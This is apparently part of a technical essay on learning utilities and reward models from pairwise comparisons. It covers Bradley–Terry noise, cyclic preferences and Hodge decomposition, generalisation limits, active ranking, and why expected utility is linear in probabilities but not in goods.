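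Only the order of the scores matters for a system that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The size of the differences also matters in the usual form of RLHF, where the model's reward is the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often and the penalty has a weight of 1. The best policy gives the higher-scored answer 73% of the time if the score difference is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3.

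### Choices between gambles

Averaging scores over lotteries, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does, describes people's choices only if they weigh outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues tested this on 9,831 pairs of gambles. Participants were paid according to one of their choices. The researchers then trained a series of networks to predict how many people would choose each gamble, removing one restriction at a time.

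The most restricted of these networks learned a utility for each payoff, multiplied it by the payoff's probability and added up the results for each gamble. It then applied a logistic function to the difference between the two gambles' totals to predict the choice. This combines von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility rule with Bradley and Terry's noise model. The table shows how often four of the networks predicted the majority's choice.

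| Network | What it can represent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility for money, with true probabilities as weights | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Also distorted probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility curves and two probability curves, mixed according to both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted | Any function of the two gambles together | 84.81% |

People don't weigh outcomes linearly by probability, but assuming they do causes only a modest error. Allowing for distorted probabilities improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. The learned curve overweighted medium and low probabilities, but by much less than researchers usually find.

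The largest improvement in prediction came from letting one gamble affect the value of the other. This dependence is a bigger problem for preference learning than distorted probabilities. A network that scores each option separately can learn whatever value people give to a whole gamble, however they distort its probabilities, but it can't represent a value that changes with the alternative.

However, some of this may be noise. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that networks trained on these online choices predicted earlier laboratory choices poorly, and vice versa. The two groups differed most when one gamble was clearly better. When one gamble was better in every respect, the share of people who chose it was usually between 84% and 100% in the laboratory, but between 62% and 97% online.

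Thomas and colleagues could explain more than half of the discrepancy by assuming that 27.6% of the online participants guessed, and that the log-odds for the rest were 0.62 times those in the laboratory. Since log-odds are score differences, the scores fitted to online and laboratory choices would differ even if both groups had the same underlying preferences. The table applies these two numbers to three laboratory results.

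| Share choosing B in the laboratory | Score gap | Predicted share online | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% | 0.18 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 76% | 1.17 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 82% | 1.54 |

The guessers change the relative spacing of the scores as well as the unit. The smallest gap shrinks to a little under half its size, and the largest shrinks to a third because no majority can exceed 86% with this many people guessing. The guessers may also account for part of the context effect. The mixture of theories predicts a fixed share of bad choices whenever one gamble is clearly better, and a fixed share of guessers would produce the same pattern.

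### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose someone prefers vanilla to chocolate with strength 2, chocolate to mint with strength 2, and mint to vanilla with strength 1, where the strengths could be ratings or log-odds. One commenter on Kirchner's post suggested handling cyclic preferences like these with the Hodge decomposition, which doesn't need a neural network.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, use it to split a set of comparisons into a part that comes from scores and a part that runs in cycles. They choose the scores whose differences are closest to the observed strengths, as measured by the sum of squared errors. When the data cover every pair once, each item's score is the total strength of its wins minus that of its losses, divided by the number of items:

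- vanilla: (2 − 1) / 3 = 1/3
- chocolate: (2 − 2) / 3 = 0
- mint: (1 − 2) / 3 = −1/3

| Preference | Strength | Score difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla over chocolate | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Chocolate over mint | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Mint over vanilla | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |

The remainder is a cycle in which every preference is equally strong. The two parts are at right angles, so their sums of squares, 2/3 for the scores and 25/3 for the cycle, add up to 9, the total for this person's answers. The scores account for only about 7% of that total. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, and here the remainder is so large that vanilla's first place means very little.

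A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't provide this certificate. If the strengths are log-odds, it gives scores of about 0.20, 0 and −0.20, in the same order. Its average loss is 0.683, barely below the 0.693 of Kirchner's coin-flipping baseline. But this person is fairly predictable, since a model that stored a separate probability for each pair would have a loss of 0.44. If the three preferences were equally strong and free of mistakes, the best scores would all be equal and the loss would be exactly 0.693. Comparing the loss with the baseline therefore can't distinguish someone who doesn't care from someone with firm but cyclic preferences.

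The same cancellation compressed the scores around the loops in Kirchner's experiment. His program did not derive the order from values, so the close scores are evidence only of conflicting labels, not of elements with similar values.

With more items, the decomposition also separates cycles among three items from longer cycles that can't be built from three-item ones. Jiang and colleagues give the example of food lovers who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group. These cycles are local, so one can trust the ranking of the groups but not the ranking within each group.

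A remainder can appear even when the preferences aren't circular. Suppose A beats B with a strength of 1, B beats C with 5, and A beats C with 1. These preferences are transitive, but the fitted scores are 2/3, 4/3 and −2, which put B above A even though A beats B. The remainder, again 5/3, measures how far the strengths are from adding up, which would require A to beat C with a strength of 6.

Another method is to find the order that reverses the fewest labels. Here that order is A, B, C, which reverses none. For the ice creams, reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the circle, so the count doesn't decide between them. Reversing the weakest preference gives vanilla, chocolate, mint, the same order as before. If all three are equally strong, the choice is arbitrary, and any choice discards a preference the person has. The Hodge scores are equal in that case, which wrongly implies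 that the person is indifferent between the flavours.

Finding the order that reverses the fewest labels is also much harder than computing the Hodge scores, which requires only a least-squares calculation that is easy for long lists. Noga Alon proved in 2006 that finding this order is NP-hard even with exactly one label for every pair, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the list grows. The number of possible orders grows from six for three ice creams to more than two quintillion for twenty items.

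### Keeping the cycles

Circular preferences are sometimes real preferences rather than mistakes that a model should remove. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani found that many violations of transitivity were genuine, and Jiang and colleagues note that even one person can have such preferences if they judge by several criteria. In the Distinguishing Feature model of Parhi and Rajkumar (2023), each item has several features, and the result of a comparison depends on the feature that best distinguishes the two items.

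This model can reproduce the circular preferences between cars. Give each car a rating for speed, safety and beauty.

| Car | Speed | Safety | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A beats B because they differ most in speed, B beats C because they differ most in safety, and C beats A because they differ most in beauty. Adding up the ratings would give every car 3 points, so the totals would not reflect any of these preferences. Parhi and Rajkumar show that three features are enough to represent cycles of any length, though not every possible pattern of preferences. They learn the features with a Siamese network and report that it predicts unseen comparisons at least as well as standard methods on synthetic and real data.

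Predicting this person's choices more accurately still doesn't determine which car to buy. There is no highest score, so a machine acting for them has nothing to maximise. A single utility function would give it something to maximise, which is a good practical reason to use one, but that doesn't make the function an accurate account of what the person wants.

Another commenter on Kirchner's post doubted that a utility function should approximate highly inconsistent preferences, and suggested that an AI might point out the inconsistencies and ask people to resolve them. Kirchner mentioned coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through, but admitted that it isn't very computable. Asking is more practical, and a large remainder in the Hodge decomposition shows which comparisons to ask about. But asking only works if the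 cycle is in one person's preferences. Three people can each rank vanilla, chocolate and mint consistently, and so have nothing to resolve, while the majority prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla.

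## From a sample of pairs to every outcome

Kaarel, the commenter who objected to Kirchner's basis, first considered finding the utilities of a random subset of outcomes and predicting the rest with linear regression or something more complicated. He then preferred to train a network on labelled pairs. The labelled outcomes replace Kirchner's elementary outcomes, and the method doesn't assume that outcomes form a linear space.

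Written out as an argument, the proposal looks like this:

1. People can say which outcome is better for many pairs in a sample.
2. Training can bring a network's scores into line with those answers.
3. The network accepts a description of any outcome, in the sample or not.
4. Therefore the network's scores give the utility of any outcome.

The first three statements are close enough to true, at least for people whose answers are fairly consistent. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because a scorer can rank every labelled pair correctly and still get everything else wrong.

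### Two scorers that fit the same labels

Suppose someone compares one, two and three scoops of ice cream, and always prefers more. Describe each outcome by its number of scoops, x. One scorer that fits these answers is f(x) = x. Another is

g(x) = x − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

The product is zero when x is 1, 2 or 3, so f(x) = g(x) for all three outcomes in the sample.

| Scoops | f | g |
|---|---|---|
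| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 |
| 10 | 10 | −494 |

The two scorers have the same loss on the training pairs, but f ranks four scoops above everything in the sample and g ranks it below everything. Neither is obviously right. Most people who like three scoops would not think four are worse than one, but ten might well be.

A label on four scoops would distinguish f from g, but multiplying the product by (x − 4) gives another scorer that agrees with f up to four scoops and disagrees at five. We can do the same for any scorer and any finite sample by adding a function that is zero on every outcome in the sample and large somewhere else. A big enough network can approximate either the original scorer or the new one as closely as we like.

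So the argument must also assume that the scorer that training happens to find agrees with the person outside the sample. Whether it does depends on how the inputs describe the outcomes, how the person's values vary with those descriptions, and which outcomes are in the sample.

### What fills the gap

Outcomes that differ in value need different inputs. Ten scoops for one person and ten scoops shared among ten friends both have x = 10, so any scorer that takes only x as input gives them the same score, however many labels it is trained on. Adding detail to the description fixes this, but if the detail includes the date, the weather and the colour of the bowl, every outcome has a different input, and the network has to learn from the labels which differences to ignore.

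Similar inputs also need to have similar values. Suppose that moving a distance r in the input space changes the person's utility by at most Lr and the network's score by at most Mr. If the network is off by e at some labelled outcome, then at any outcome within r of it the network is off by at most

e + (L + M)r.

This excludes scorers like g, which drops by 5 between three scoops and four. Ordinary training does not limit M, although networks trained by gradient descent often learn fairly smooth functions.

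But people's values aren't always smooth. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) discuss how people decide which of two patients should get a kidney. In an earlier interview study, some participants considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. A linear model can't represent this threshold, because if it adds a point for the first dependent, it has to add another for each one after that. Cousins and colleagues say that a neural network may learn the threshold but wouldn't explain the threshold's role in the decision.

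Finally, the sample has to cover the outcomes of interest. The error bound above is of little use if the nearest labelled outcome is far away, as it usually is when there are many features. Suppose each outcome has ten features on a scale from 0 to 1, and we want a labelled outcome within 0.1 of every possible outcome on every feature. A grid with five values per feature would need 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, labelled outcomes. With twenty features it would need about 95 trillion. Nobody will collect that many labels, so a scorer that works when trained on a realistic sample must depend on an assumption stronger than smoothness.

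### Counting the comparisons

Assumptions about how outcomes are related can reduce the number of comparisons needed to rank them. Without any, a list of n outcomes can be in any of n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). In the worst case, each answer to "which is better?" rules out at most half of the orders still possible, so some orders take at least log₂(n!) answers to find. This is about 8,530 answers for 1,000 outcomes and 1.52 million for 100,000.

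Kirchner's post gives figures of 3,000 and 500,000 comparisons. Both equal n log n with a base-10 logarithm, but the base should be 2 because each answer is yes or no. He thought someone could make 3,000 comparisons in an afternoon, or about one every four seconds. At that pace, 8,530 comparisons would take nine and a half hours, and 1.52 million would take 42 forty-hour weeks.

Now suppose each outcome has two known features, such as the sunshine and the food on a holiday, and utility is a weighted sum of them. Doubling both weights doesn't change the order of the holidays, so only the direction of the pair of weights matters, which we can picture as a hand on a clock. For any two holidays, the person is indifferent when the hand lies along a particular line through the centre, and the preference reverses when the hand crosses that line. Ten holidays make 45 pairs, and 45 lines cut the clock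 into at most 90 sectors. The order is the same throughout a sector, so at most 90 orders are possible, compared with 3.6 million for ten unrelated holidays.

With ten features, each pair of outcomes defines a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line in higher dimensions, that divides the space of weights. For 100,000 outcomes there are about five billion hyperplanes. They create about 2²⁷⁰ regions, each corresponding to a possible order of the outcomes, so the minimum number of answers needed to identify the order is about 270 instead of 1.52 million.

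The formula behind this estimate comes from *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011), which addresses a slightly more general problem. It assumes that each of n objects has a known position in a space of d dimensions and that a person ranks the objects by their distance from some ideal point. The number of possible rankings then grows like n²ᵈ/(2ᵈd!). A linear utility is the special case where the ideal point is so far away that only its direction matters. Specifying a direction takes one fewer number than specifying a point, so the estimate above uses d = 9 instead of 10.

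Jamieson and Nowak also give an algorithm that gets close to the minimum. It adds the objects to the ranking one at a time, in random order, and requests a comparison only if the earlier answers and the known positions don't already imply the result. After k objects, the earlier answers confine the ideal point to a small region, and the chance that a new comparison cuts through this region is of order 1/k². The new object has about k possible comparisons, so the expected number needed is of order 1/k. Summed over all the objects, this grows like log n, and the total for a typical ranking is a constant multiple of d log n.

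Their example is an eye test. There are millions of possible lens prescriptions, but an optician who understands how they relate to each other finds a good one by asking "better or worse?" a few times.

Choosing pairs at random works far less well. To determine the exact ranking, the sample must include the particular pairs whose hyperplanes border the right region, and there are at least d of them. With ten dimensions, a random half of all pairs includes a given ten only about one time in a thousand. An even chance of including all ten requires roughly 93% of the pairs, which for 100,000 objects is more than 4.6 billion questions. This seems to be a serious problem for language model developers, who mostly don't choose each question based on the previous answers.

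Most of the billions of comparisons needed for an exact ranking only settle which of two nearly equal outcomes is slightly better. A scorer that gets a few of these pairs wrong is usually good enough.

### Random pairs and chosen pairs

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, work out what changes when some errors are acceptable. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of m known features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Whether a learner can predict the answers to new comparisons, or recover the weights, depends on how noisy the answers are and on whether the pairs arrive at random or the learner can choose them.

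| Goal | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Predict new answers, no noise | Easy | Easy |
| Predict new answers, with noise | Feasible if the features are well spread and near-ties are rare | Feasible under similar conditions |
| Recover the weights, no noise | Impossible for some sources of pairs | Easy |
| Recover the weights, with noise | Feasible under Bradley–Terry if the pairs differ in every direction | Feasible under Bradley–Terry |

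Predicting new comparisons is easy when the training pairs are random and their labels have no noise. The number of labels needed grows only with m/ε, where m is the number of features and ε is the share of new comparisons the learner may get wrong. For ten features and an error rate of 5%, the learner needs on the order of a few hundred labels, however many outcomes there are. The guarantee applies only to new pairs from the same source as the training pairs.

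That condition matters a great deal for the weights. Suppose that in every pair, one holiday has both more sunshine and better food than the other. Everyone picks that holiday, whatever their weights, so the labels contain no information about how someone trades sunshine against food. A learner could predict every further pair of this kind perfectly and still be unable to predict the person's choice between a sunny place with bad food and a rainy place with good food. Ge and colleagues use pairs like these to prove that no number of noiseless random comparisons is always enough to recover the weights.

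Noise in a person's choices can help us learn the weights in their utility function. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for sunshine and 0.3 for food, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with differences in utility measured in log-odds. If two holidays differ by 1 in sunshine and not at all in food, the person picks the sunnier one 67% of the time. If they differ by 1 in food alone, the person picks the one with better food 57% of the time. Someone who made no mistakes would always pick the better holiday in both cases, whatever the positive weights. With noise, we can work out the weights from the frequencies, because the model ties the rate of mistakes to the difference in utility. This works only if the noise has the form the model assumes, and in real choices it often doesn't, as the free coffee example showed.

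Noise also makes prediction harder if nearly all the pairs are close, because comparing a close pair is almost a coin toss and learning which answer is more common takes a huge number of labels. Ge and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this for every source of pairs. Prediction becomes feasible if the features are reasonably spread out and few pairs are nearly tied. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy Ge and colleagues' condition on the noise.

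A learner who can choose the pairs can find the weights by asking questions that each split the remaining range of one weight in half. The answer shows which half contains the weight. With ten features, finding every weight to within 0.01 takes around 70 questions if every split is even. If answers are noisy, the learner asks each question many times and uses the majority answer. If there is no clear majority, the person is close to indifferent, so the weights lie near the dividing line.

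This requires outcomes with exactly the right features for each question, and such outcomes may not exist or make sense to anyone. In slides on the paper, Ge and colleagues describe ensuring that made-up questions are meaningful as an open problem. For language models, the learner would need two answers whose features differ by a prescribed vector, and a person would have to read both and judge which is better.

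### Fixed features and learned features

All these savings depend on knowing the features before the first comparison. Ge and colleagues leave utilities represented by neural networks to later work. Kaarel's network seems different in kind, since he assumed no linear structure.

But a standard scoring network is linear in its own last-layer features. Everything before the final layer turns the outcome x into a list of numbers, h(x), and the final layer computes

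u(x) = w · h(x) + b,

a weighted sum plus a constant. In *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, h(x) is the last hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta.

The design therefore always includes a linear read-out, which by itself implies nothing about outcomes. Any utility function can be written this way, with the utility itself as the only feature and a weight of 1. It does matter whether h is fixed before anyone collects comparisons or learned from them.

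The ice cream example shows the difference. Multiplied out, the strange scorer is

g(x) = −x³ + 6x² − 10x + 6,

which is a weighted sum of x, x² and x³, plus a constant. If x is the only feature, utility has to be a straight line, and the labels on one, two and three scoops force four scoops to the top. If the network can construct x² and x³ as well, it can fit either f or g, and the labels no longer settle anything about four scoops. Linearity rules out g only if somebody has already restricted the features.

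Fixing many features saves fewer answers than fixing a few. The last hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 numbers. If they were fixed and utility were linear in them, the same formula would give a minimum of nearly 90,000 answers to order 100,000 outcomes, far below 1.52 million but far above 270. If training can also change the features, the formula gives no limit, because the network can rearrange the outcomes as well as reweight their features.

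Reward models fall somewhere between these two cases. Their features come from training on text, before anyone labels a preference, and training on the comparisons then adjusts those features. How much adjustment the features need is partly an empirical question, which researchers test by fitting linear probes to the unadjusted features. Kaarel thought that if one uses preference data to find a suitable embedding, the same data would probably solve the whole problem in one step, so a separate basis of outcomes would add little.

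Both sides of the dispute are partly right. Kaarel's method doesn't need outcomes to form a linear space, but it needs some other restriction to replace that one. With a neural network, the restriction comes from a combination of the input format, the architecture, the earlier training and when training is stopped. All of these are harder to inspect than a list of ten features.

### What a network found in the Moral Machine

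A slightly wrong restriction can be better than none when data are scarce, but worse when data are plentiful. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) shows both effects on the same data. The data come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from over two hundred countries made about forty million decisions on whom a driverless car should save. The study used the roughly 15 million in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

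The simplest model gives each of twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, a fixed utility. A group's value is the sum of its members' utilities, and choices between groups follow the Bradley–Terry model. A second model instead penalizes a group if saving it means swerving or if its members are crossing illegally. The "hybrid" model combines these penalties with the utilities and has 22 parameters.

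Agrawal and colleagues compared the additive models with a plain neural network that had more than three thousand parameters. Its 42 inputs describe the characters on both sides, which side the car is on and the crossing signal. They trained all the models on samples of different sizes, keeping a fifth of each sample for testing. On small samples, the additive models did very well and the network did poorly. With more data, the additive models hardly improved, while the network kept improving and eventually overtook them.

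People's choices had patterns that no set of fixed utilities and penalties could capture. These patterns would have been hard to find by hand, because the characters and circumstances can combine in more than 11,000 ways even taking only three at a time. Looking for the decisions that the additive model predicts worst doesn't work well either, because in a large data set the largest errors are often noise. In the largest error here, a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Over 99% of 649 participants supposedly chose to kill the people. The additive model and the network both predicted a strong preference for saving the people, which suggests that something was wrong with the data.

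Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the additive model with the network's predictions instead of the raw choices, and added terms where the two disagreed. Terms for differences between groups, such as sex and age, closed much of the gap. They also used the comparison to identify three effects, which they confirmed in new experiments and call criminal dehumanization, age of responsibility and asymmetric notions of responsibility. An age of responsibility means that crossing illegally counts against adults more than against children. The hybrid model can't represent this, because it subtracts the same penalty from any group that crosses illegally.

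This is good evidence that a network can find interactions that an additive utility misses, but it isn't quite a test of Kaarel's proposal, because the network takes both groups as input together instead of scoring each one separately. It could give a girl on the left a different weight from a girl on the right, or let the value of one group depend on the other, so some of its advantage may come from patterns that no single score can represent. The test dilemmas were also a random part of the same data, so a good result on them is little evidence of how the network would do on a dilemma involving, for example, a character who never appeared in the experiment.

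Cousins and colleagues try to get some of the network's flexibility while keeping the role of each feature visible. Their models first transform each feature, for instance by applying a threshold, and the transformation can depend on another feature. A fixed rule such as Bradley–Terry then combines the results. The researchers report that these models are at least as accurate as earlier ones on kidney allocation decisions.

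### Data unlike the training set

Researchers usually measure how well a reward model generalises by its accuracy on comparisons it didn't see in training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines this as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. The theory predicts high accuracy on unseen pairs from the same source as the training pairs, but pairs from a different source are a harder test.

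*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow preferences stated in the prompt. Each item has four answers in different styles. For each answer, a language model writes a prompt asking for that answer's distinctive style, then paraphrases the prompt twice, making twelve prompts per item. The best answer therefore changes with the prompt. A model that always preferred the same style would average 50% over the four styles, the same as a coin toss.

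| Reward model | Average accuracy | Lowest category | Highest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 65.85% (reasoning) | 73.24% (safety) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 67.99% | 63.78% (reasoning) | 71.48% (safety) |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.33% | 64.25% (reasoning) | 69.71% (chat) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.66% | 61.88% (reasoning) | 66.85% (chat) |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.68% | 59.23% (reasoning) | 65.13% (chat) |

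Another model averaged only 54.48%. These models have learned something that carries over to stated preferences, but even the first one in the table gets three pairs in ten wrong. The figures don't show why. The models' features may not represent the requested style, or they may represent it but the training comparisons did little to make the final layer use it.

How well a reward model generalises also depends on its design. *GRAM* (2025) compares ordinary scoring models with generative reward models, which are language models that read both answers together to judge them. The scoring models generalised less well, even with extra techniques meant to help them. But any model that reads both answers together, including a generative one, can produce preference cycles.

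Fixed test sets may also miss the worst failures, because they contain only the pairs somebody thought to include. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) search for failures directly. They start with a large pool of unlabelled prompts, find the answers on which two reward models disagree most, and have a judge decide which model is right. In the ice cream example, if f and g agree on one, two and three scoops, this means asking about ten. The method found systematic failures with few new labels. But it misses mistakes that both models make, because the models don't disagree there, and reward models built from similar language models and similar comparisons may well make the same mistakes.

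## Utility is linear in probabilities, not in goods

A scorer trained on few labels needs some restriction on how outcomes relate to each other, and Kirchner's basis would be a very strong restriction. Twenty things that a person might or might not get, such as a risotto, a pair of shoes or an ice cream, make 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. If the utilities of the separate things add up, and getting nothing has a utility of zero, twenty numbers are enough to calculate the utility of every combination.

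### The proposal

Kirchner hoped for a basis from which one could reach all the relevant outcomes by linear interpolation, which means moving along a straight line and changing the value in proportion to the distance moved. If one outcome is worth 0 and another 6, the outcome a third of the way from the first to the second is worth 2.

Kirchner said that a basis always exists, adding in a footnote that this requires accepting Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory used to prove that every vector space has a basis. But the proof starts from a vector space, where any two members can be added and any member can be multiplied by any number. It doesn't show that outcomes form such a space, and it gives no method for finding the basis. Kirchner partly saw this. After suggesting an embedding of computer programs instead of sentences, he wondered what happens when one subtracts FizzBuzz, a beginner's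 programming exercise, from the Fibonacci sequence. The question has no answer until someone defines subtraction for programs, and subtraction would also have to be defined for outcomes such as eating a risotto or stubbing a toe.

He was hopeful because of the arithmetic of word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen". Kaarel doubted that utility would be linear even if outcomes formed a linear space, because the utility of having both chocolate and vanilla ice cream is generally not close to the sum of the utilities of having each alone.

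### Half a portion and half a chance

Kirchner replied that utility should be linear by definition, and gave a derivation that he called hand-wavy. A is an outcome, 0 is getting nothing, and E stands for the expected value:

1. u(A) = Eu(A)
2. = Eu(0.5 × (2A) + 0.5 × (0))
3. = 0.5 × u(2A) + 0 × u(0)
4. = 0.5 × u(2A)

Let A be one bowl of ice cream. Line 1 is valid because a sure outcome is a lottery with a single prize. Line 2 rewrites one bowl as half of two bowls plus half of nothing, which is true when 0.5 is a quantity of ice cream. Line 3 applies the expected utility rule, which is valid only if 0.5 is the probability of getting two bowls. The coefficient of u(0) in line 3 should also be 0.5, but this makes no difference if getting nothing has utility 0. Line 4 drops the u(0) term.

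So the coefficient changes meaning between lines 2 and 3. One bowl is half of two bowls, but it isn't the same as a coin toss between two bowls and none. Suppose no ice cream has utility 0, two bowls have utility 1, and one bowl has utility 0.7 because the second bowl is less enjoyable than the first. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 and the sure bowl 0.7, although the derivation makes them equal.

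Kaarel spotted this and replied that, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's notation, a number in front of an outcome can only be a probability, so 2A would be a lottery in which A has probability 2. That makes no sense, and even if probabilities above 1 were allowed, 2A still wouldn't mean twice as much ice cream.

Some people may really be indifferent between one bowl and a coin toss for two. But that is a fact about their appetite, and the theorem doesn't imply it. If it did, the same steps would work for anything. Applied ten times to a house, they give

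u(1 house) = u(1,024 houses) / 1,024,

so every homeowner would be indifferent between keeping the house and swapping it for a 1 in 1,024 chance of owning 1,024 of them.

### Either flavour or both

Suppose a series of lotteries has given vanilla a utility of 0.6, chocolate 0.8, both together 0.9 and neither 0. The middle column of the table uses this scale. The last column adds 10 to every utility, which is allowed because the zero point is arbitrary.

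| | Neither at 0 | Neither at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| Chocolate | 0.8 | 10.8 |
| 50% chance of each | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| Both | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| Vanilla's utility plus chocolate's | 1.4 | 21.4 |

A 50% chance of each flavour must have a utility of 0.7, halfway between the utilities of the two flavours. The theorem doesn't determine the utility of getting both flavours together, which could be 0.9, or 1.4, or 0.5 for someone who hates mixing them.

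The last row also shows that the sum isn't meaningful by itself. Moving the zero raises every outcome and every lottery by 10, but it raises the sum by 20. The weights in a lottery add up to 1, so the average moves with the scale, while a plain sum counts the shift twice. We can average two temperatures in Celsius for the same reason that we can't usefully add them. To say that utilities add up, one has to measure them from getting neither thing, which gives

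u(both) = u(vanilla) + u(chocolate) − u(neither).

This version doesn't depend on the zero point. It is false of the person in the table, for whom the right-hand side is 1.4.

### Mixture spaces

In 1953 Israel Herstein and John Milnor worked out what kind of set the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem really needs. They called it a mixture set, and many authors now call it a mixture space. Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, gives the definition. There is an operation that takes two members, x and y, and a number λ between 0 and 1, and returns another member, written xλy. It has to satisfy three rules:

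- x1y = x. A lottery that gives x with probability 1 is just x.
- xλy = y(1 − λ)x. The order in which we list the prizes doesn't matter.
- (xλy)μy = x(λμ)y. If there is a chance μ of playing a lottery that gives x with chance λ, and every other branch gives y, the overall chance of x is λμ.

Preferences over such a set are complete, transitive, continuous and independent if and only if some function U represents them and satisfies

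U(xλy) = λU(x) + (1 − λ)U(y).

Continuity here means, roughly, that preferences don't jump as λ changes smoothly. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) proves that any of three versions of it is sufficient. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, derives the expected utility result for lotteries as a corollary. Every lottery is a mixture of sure outcomes, so its utility must be the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

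The theorem makes utility linear along mixtures, but doesn't cover other operations. The mixtures need not be probabilistic. Amounts of goods also form a mixture set if xλy means a bundle with λ times the amounts in x plus 1 − λ times the amounts in y. If preferences were independent with respect to that kind of mixing, utility could be linear in amounts, which would give Kirchner the space he needs.

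Utility usually isn't linear in amounts of goods. As Denti states independence, if x and y are equally good, an even mixture of x with any z must be as good as an even mixture of y with z. Let x be two left shoes and y two right shoes, which are equally useless, and let z also be two left shoes. If mixing means averaging the amounts, x with z gives two left shoes, but y with z gives one left shoe and one right shoe. Independence would then require a wearable pair to be no better than two left shoes. If mixing means tossing a coin, y with z gives either two right shoes or two left shoes, which are both useless, so the condition holds.

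Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed in their book that the two alternatives in a gamble are mutually exclusive, so one can't complement the other, as goods owned together can. *Expected utility*, a web page on representing preferences, likewise defines the consequences of a lottery as mutually exclusive. Someone who could win either a left shoe or a right shoe never gets the pair. This is why independence is at least plausible for lotteries, even though Allais showed that people's actual choices can violate it.

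Mongin remarks that lotteries are virtually the only use decision theorists have found for mixture sets. Physical mixing can break even the rule that mixing a thing with itself changes nothing. In a chemistry example he reports, two different gasolines, each with an octane number of 100, make a blend with an octane number of 105. The rule fails here if fuels are described by octane number alone, because the two gasolines then count as the same thing.

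O'Callaghan uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's example of milk, tea and coffee, and observes that people often choose between mixtures of milk and tea but not between mixtures of tea and coffee. He extends Herstein and Milnor's theorem to sets in which only some pairs have mixtures. But even when people mix two drinks, the value of the mixture needn't lie between the values of its ingredients. Many people prefer tea with a little milk to either tea or milk alone.

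A basis also requires adding and scaling, but a mixture operation can only average two things, not add them or double one. Mongin gives examples of mixture sets that don't fit into any vector space. One has three members, and mixing any two in any proportion returns one of the two, as in rock-paper-scissors. A linear utility on that set must give all three the same value. Mongin proves that any mixture set satisfying two further rules does fit into a vector space, and ordinary lotteries satisfy both.

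So lotteries have a basis, and Kaarel pointed out that it is easy to find. It consists of the lotteries that give one outcome for certain. With 100,000 outcomes, this basis has 100,000 members, so scoring it means scoring every outcome, which the basis was supposed to avoid.

### When the utilities of parts add up

Utilities of different goods do sometimes add up, and coin tosses can be used to test whether they do. In one gamble, heads gives vanilla and tails gives chocolate. In another, heads gives both flavours and tails gives neither. Each gamble gives a 50% chance of vanilla and a 50% chance of chocolate, so they differ only in whether the two come together. Someone has additively independent preferences if they are indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probability of each amount of each good, taken separately. Peter Fishburn proved in 1965 that utility is additive exactly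 when this condition holds, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made it a standard tool in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

The link is simple. If the gambles are equally good,

½u(both) + ½u(neither) = ½u(vanilla) + ½u(chocolate),

and doubling both sides gives the additive formula from the ice cream example. The person in that example values the first gamble at 0.7 and the second at 0.45, so they fail the test.

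For amounts x and y of two goods, let u₁(x) and u₂(y) be the utilities of each good alone, both scaled from 0 to 1. Put the whole utility at 0 for neither good and at 1 for the full amount of both. The additive form is

u(x, y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y), with k₁ + k₂ = 1.

Keeney and Raiffa also describe a weaker condition, utility independence. It lets the person care whether the goods arrive together, but requires that their preferences between lotteries over one good don't depend on how much of the other they have. This leads to

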